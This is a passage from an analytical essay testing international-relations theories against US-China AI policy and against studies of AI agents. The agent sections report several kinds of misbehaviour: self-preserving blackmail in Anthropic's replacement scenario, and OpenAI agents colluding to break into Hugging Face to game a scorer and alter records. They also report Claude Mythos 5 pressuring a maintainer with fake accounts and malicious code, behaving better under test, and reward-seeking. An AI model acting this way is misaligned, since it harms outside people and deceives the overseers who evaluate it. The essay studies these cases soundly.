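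Trump's concern about China stayed much the same through these changes. In September he had resisted calls to slow down on the grounds that China would catch up. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This continuity supports the realist view, which would give more weight to the wish to stay ahead than to the warmer language. Constructivists can reply that the belief that someone will win is itself an idea that people have promoted. They can also point out that Trump described AI's dangers more seriously before agreeing to the military understanding. But the incident channel came only 12 days after the "hoax" remark, so his public language is a poor guide to the order in which his views and his policy changed.

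Official documents are a steadier record than speeches. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses such documents to study how the United States, the European Union and China present AI as a security matter. It starts from securitisation theory, a constructivist approach in which an issue becomes a security matter when leaders persuade others that it threatens them badly enough to justify exceptional measures.

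Guo and Zhang collected laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025. A program moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. It then measured how much more often two terms met than chance would predict:

NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. A result of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. If "safety" appears in 10 per cent of windows, "robustness" in 2 per cent and both in 1 per cent, they appear together five times as often as chance predicts, and the result is about 0.35.

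Guo and Zhang drew a network for each government, linking terms that often appear together. They counted each term's links, then counted again, giving more weight to links with well-connected terms.

| | Terms with the most links | Terms with the most weighted links | Words closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk, AI system | Conformity assessment, notified body | Health, security |
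| United States | Risk, AI | Education, employment | Robustness, reliability |
| China | Safety/security, AI | Generated content, labelling | Stability, evaluation |

They conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. The European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to improve, and China treats it as part of how society works. If they are right, Washington and Beijing could agree to report "serious incidents" and still disagree about what counts as one. A chatbot that spread political rumours might seem serious to Chinese officials and trivial to American ones.

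The evidence for this is suggestive. Some of the expected links appeared, such as the one between safety and stability in China, but others did not make the top five, including those between safety and "harm" or "bias" in the United States. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so part of the difference may come from translation. The program also made terms such as "AI" and "safety" look more central by keeping some links to them that it would have deleted for other terms. The American texts included Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

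The study is also about how governments see AI, whereas Wendt's argument is about how governments see each other. Governments with very different ideas can still reach narrow agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed on which missile launchers to count even though they disagreed about what their armed forces were for.

### Domestic politics and company interests

All three theories usually treat the United States as a single actor with one policy, which leaves out disagreements within the government, such as the dispute over chips in November 2026. Bessent said that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted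 "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. When the new chip rule appeared, the Commerce Department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Nvidia had a large financial interest in the outcome. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been "key drivers" of the argument that selling chips to China was good strategy.

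The balance of power between the United States and China did not change that week, so it can't explain the timing of the new rule. The scandal may be only part of the explanation. Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Chinese leaders, perhaps to gain leverage. The Chinese experts in Global Times also argued that Washington had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned.

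Money may also have influenced the earlier decisions to loosen controls, since the government stood to collect 15 per cent of the proceeds from H20 sales and 25 per cent of the value of the H200s. *Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures serve national security or industrial policy. The payments are also legally doubtful, because American law forbids fees for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the Congressional Research Service points out that chip companies have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences and they would lose the sales.

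Domestic politics therefore explains the timing and the exceptions better than any of the three theories, but it explains less well why China was the main target. Officials who favoured sales and those who opposed them both kept Nvidia's best chips from China, and neither group proposed similar limits on Britain or Japan.

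## What AI agents have done when they could seek power or cooperate, 2023 to 2026

For most of the takeover argument's history, researchers could not test it against the behavior of AI systems, because none could plan over many steps or act by itself. By 2023, language models could play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. By 2026, companies were running thousands of language-model agents at a time, which operated computers themselves and worked on tasks for hours or days.

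Theories about states suggest different expectations of these agents. Realists explain behaviour by structure, so they would expect different models to act much alike in the same situation. Institutionalists would expect a model to behave better when somebody can see what it does and when it will deal with the same party again. Constructivists would expect a model's behaviour to depend on how it acquired its aims, and so to vary with its training and with how people describe the other party to it.

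The agents' behavior fits Wendt's argument only loosely. A developer shapes a model far more directly than Wendt's two strangers shape each other, and a realist could count an inspector as part of the structure. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and people could switch them all off, so their conduct is evidence about AIs that are still under human authority.

### Models in simulated crises

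In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where a single model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later ones have not been less aggressive.

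In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, twelve of which had a deadline. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

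| | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Much of this behavior looks like offensive realism. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but more than half of its moves at nuclear levels went further than it had announced.

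But the models did not act alike. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic strikes within 16 turns. Payne concludes that who was playing mattered more than the balance of power, and counts this against structural realism. A realist could point out that GPT-5.2's restraint made it lose every game that had no deadline, which is how Mearsheimer expects trusting states to fare.

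Each pair of models played a given scenario only once, so the contrast in the alliance scenario is based on single games. The evidence that deadlines mattered is a little stronger. If they had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight deadline games. Payne treats GPT-5.2's change under deadlines as further evidence against realism, because its military strength was the same throughout. That seems wrong, since a deadline is part of the situation. In the last turn of a game there is no future cooperation to protect and no later chance to recover, so both realists and institutionalists would expect players to take more risks.

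The game also supplied several realist premises. One side had to win, so the players could not both do well. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, but the instructions had told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

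Models may also be reproducing patterns in their training text. Payne thinks their strategic habits probably come from this text, which includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue more broadly that language models absorb the whole record of human dealings, including unequal treaties, sanctions and ultimatums. Most of that record is cooperative, and so are most of a model's answers. But when a scenario gives one party great leverage over another, they argue, the model reproduces what people have often done with such leverage.

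If this is right, a model that escalates in a war game is weak evidence that anarchy makes agents compete, because the model may have learned to escalate from realists. Researchers could test this by giving models a problem with the same payoffs but no countries or weapons. Escalation would be dangerous either way. Sample suggested that leaders who have absorbed realist ideas make war more likely by acting on them, and a model that advised such leaders could also make war more likely.

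### Repeated games and shared resources

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) used a simpler game that leaves out the history and the weapons. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation makes sense for a self-interested player only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The models discussed how long a match was likely to last, as institutionalists would hope. But Payne recalls that they behaved very differently from one another over nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even with opponents that took advantage of them.

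Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether models could share a resource without ruining it. In one version, five models fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so each model can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After a second catch of the same size, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons needed for a third.

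The best of the 15 models sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and most models failed nearly every time. They did better when they could communicate with each other, and when the researchers prompted them to reason about what would happen if everyone did the same. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models failing to predict the long-term effect of their catch. That explanation doesn't require fear or rivalry, and more capable models should predict those effects better.

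Greater reasoning ability doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a group whose members could punish free-riders and one whose members could not. Some ordinary models reached high levels of cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, did much worse. All the models had the same option to punish, so the rules explain only part of the result.

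### Threats to replace a model

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several companies play roles in which their own operation was at stake. In the best-known case, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Models also resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was their only motive and their goals did not conflict with the company's.

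This resembles the argument from fear, in which an AI that wants only what its makers could spare still acts against them to avoid being switched off. But Anthropic had designed the story to leave the AI almost no option except blackmail. Sornette and colleagues also think one would expect blackmail based on human records, since it is an extreme form of hard bargaining.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. Believing that it is being watched can evidently change what a model does, as institutionalists predict. Researchers may therefore see a model behave better in tests than it would in real use.

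### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

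*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

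The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had not obtained in the required way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed.

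The attack therefore resulted from a mistake about how closely the agents were being monitored. Monitoring affected their conduct, as institutionalists expect, but it did not make them honest. They tried to make cheating look legitimate, and at least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records. In Keohane's account, inspections work because a state expects others to find out if it cheats. Inspections work much less well on a party that thinks it can alter the inspector's evidence.

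The agents also cooperated on a large scale, with no authority to make them do so. They appointed owners for shared projects, asked each other to hold off from risky steps and allowed time for vetoes, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with a cryptographic key. At least 19 agents published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent then relied on a signature without checking it.

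Some agents that were running out of time agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others pass. Several of them had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Another agent abandoned an experiment because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 20 per cent and the chance of helping at under 5 per cent.

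The agents were not rivals, which weakens an institutionalist reading of this as successful cooperation under anarchy. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, nearly all had the same kind of task, and no agent lost anything when another passed. They had no incentive to cheat one another, so they faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor much of a relative-gains problem. A researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

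Payne's games suggest that being copies of the same model was not enough to make agents cooperate. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played rival leaders, they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Copies cooperated when their tasks were compatible and fought when their tasks were opposed, which fits a theory about incentives better than one about shared identity. The episode of cooperation supports the assumption in Salib and Goldstein's model that copies may act as a single side, but only for agents with compatible goals. It doesn't show what agents working for rival companies or countries would do.

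The agents did gather power in a modest sense, collecting passwords, administrator rights and better internet access because these help with many tasks, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. But they wanted them for a narrow purpose. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

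Although the agents' aim was narrow, they were not careful. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Evidently, a party can do serious harm to outsiders without fearing them or wanting to rule them.

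These findings are uncertain because AI agents that made frequent mistakes did much of the reading. Wijk and colleagues relied on them because they had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and sometimes described the investigated agents' conduct too charitably. The numbers are probably more reliable than the explanations of the agents' motives.

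### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during one of AISI's security tests. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

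The institute ran this test 122 times with several models. Agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of those runs, according to the AISI finding quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10, out of 43 attempts. The rate was therefore about 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 1 per cent for all the other models together. All the models had the same task, so structure can't account for the gap. The conditions were also more permissive than those customers would encounter, because AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

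At first AISI could not tell how far the model had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

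Thorstad had been somewhat reassured by GPT-4o's sensible answers to moral questions, while granting that answers are weak evidence of how a model will act. Here the same model gave the right answer but did the opposite, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty".

The replays are also a small test of the constructivist prediction that a model's conduct depends on how it represents the other party. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may have treated the statement as false, or the instruction to finish the task may have influenced its behaviour more than the description did. Training may still have a large effect on its behaviour, which would also be consistent with constructivism.

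Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

A model with better aims would behave well both in tests and in use, but a model that merely recognises tests may behave well only in tests. Suppose that a model attacks in 20 per cent of runs when it thinks a situation is real and in 2 per cent when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of 3.8 per cent. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests, its attack rate in use will be 18.2 per cent.

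The maintainer posed no threat to Mythos 5 and was only an obstacle to its goal. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It attributed them to biased reasoning and the reckless pursuit of a narrow task. This is closer to the argument from appetite than to the argument from fear, though the appetite was only for one piece of data. Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic found the first three in a search of roughly 141,000 records, or about one in 47,000, but the search missed some records, and the fourth incident was later found in those.

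### Training and reward-seeking

A realist could reasonably give little weight to the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models in AISI's test, because a security exercise is very different from competing for survival, and states also behave differently from one another until the stakes are high enough. Payne's results with deadlines partly support this objection, since GPT-5.2 seemed peaceful until restraint meant certain defeat. But the objection doesn't explain why the models differed when the stakes were low.

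Training is one possible cause. In the reward-seeking study by Apollo Research and OpenAI mentioned earlier, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) led each version of OpenAI's o3 model to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader.

The versions came from the same model and faced the same choice, so the additional training is the most likely cause of the change. This is the clearest evidence in this group that a model's aims form over time, and it fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking. But it comes from only one training run, and the repeat on Olmo 3 did not confirm it.

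A model that has learned to get high scores from its grader would behave much like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which focused more on how the scorer worked than on the people whose computers they entered. It would respond to monitoring, as institutionalists predict, but only for actions that it estimated the grader could detect. Developers could improve its conduct by grading it better. Treating it as a friend or threatening it as a rival would have little effect unless doing so changed its score.
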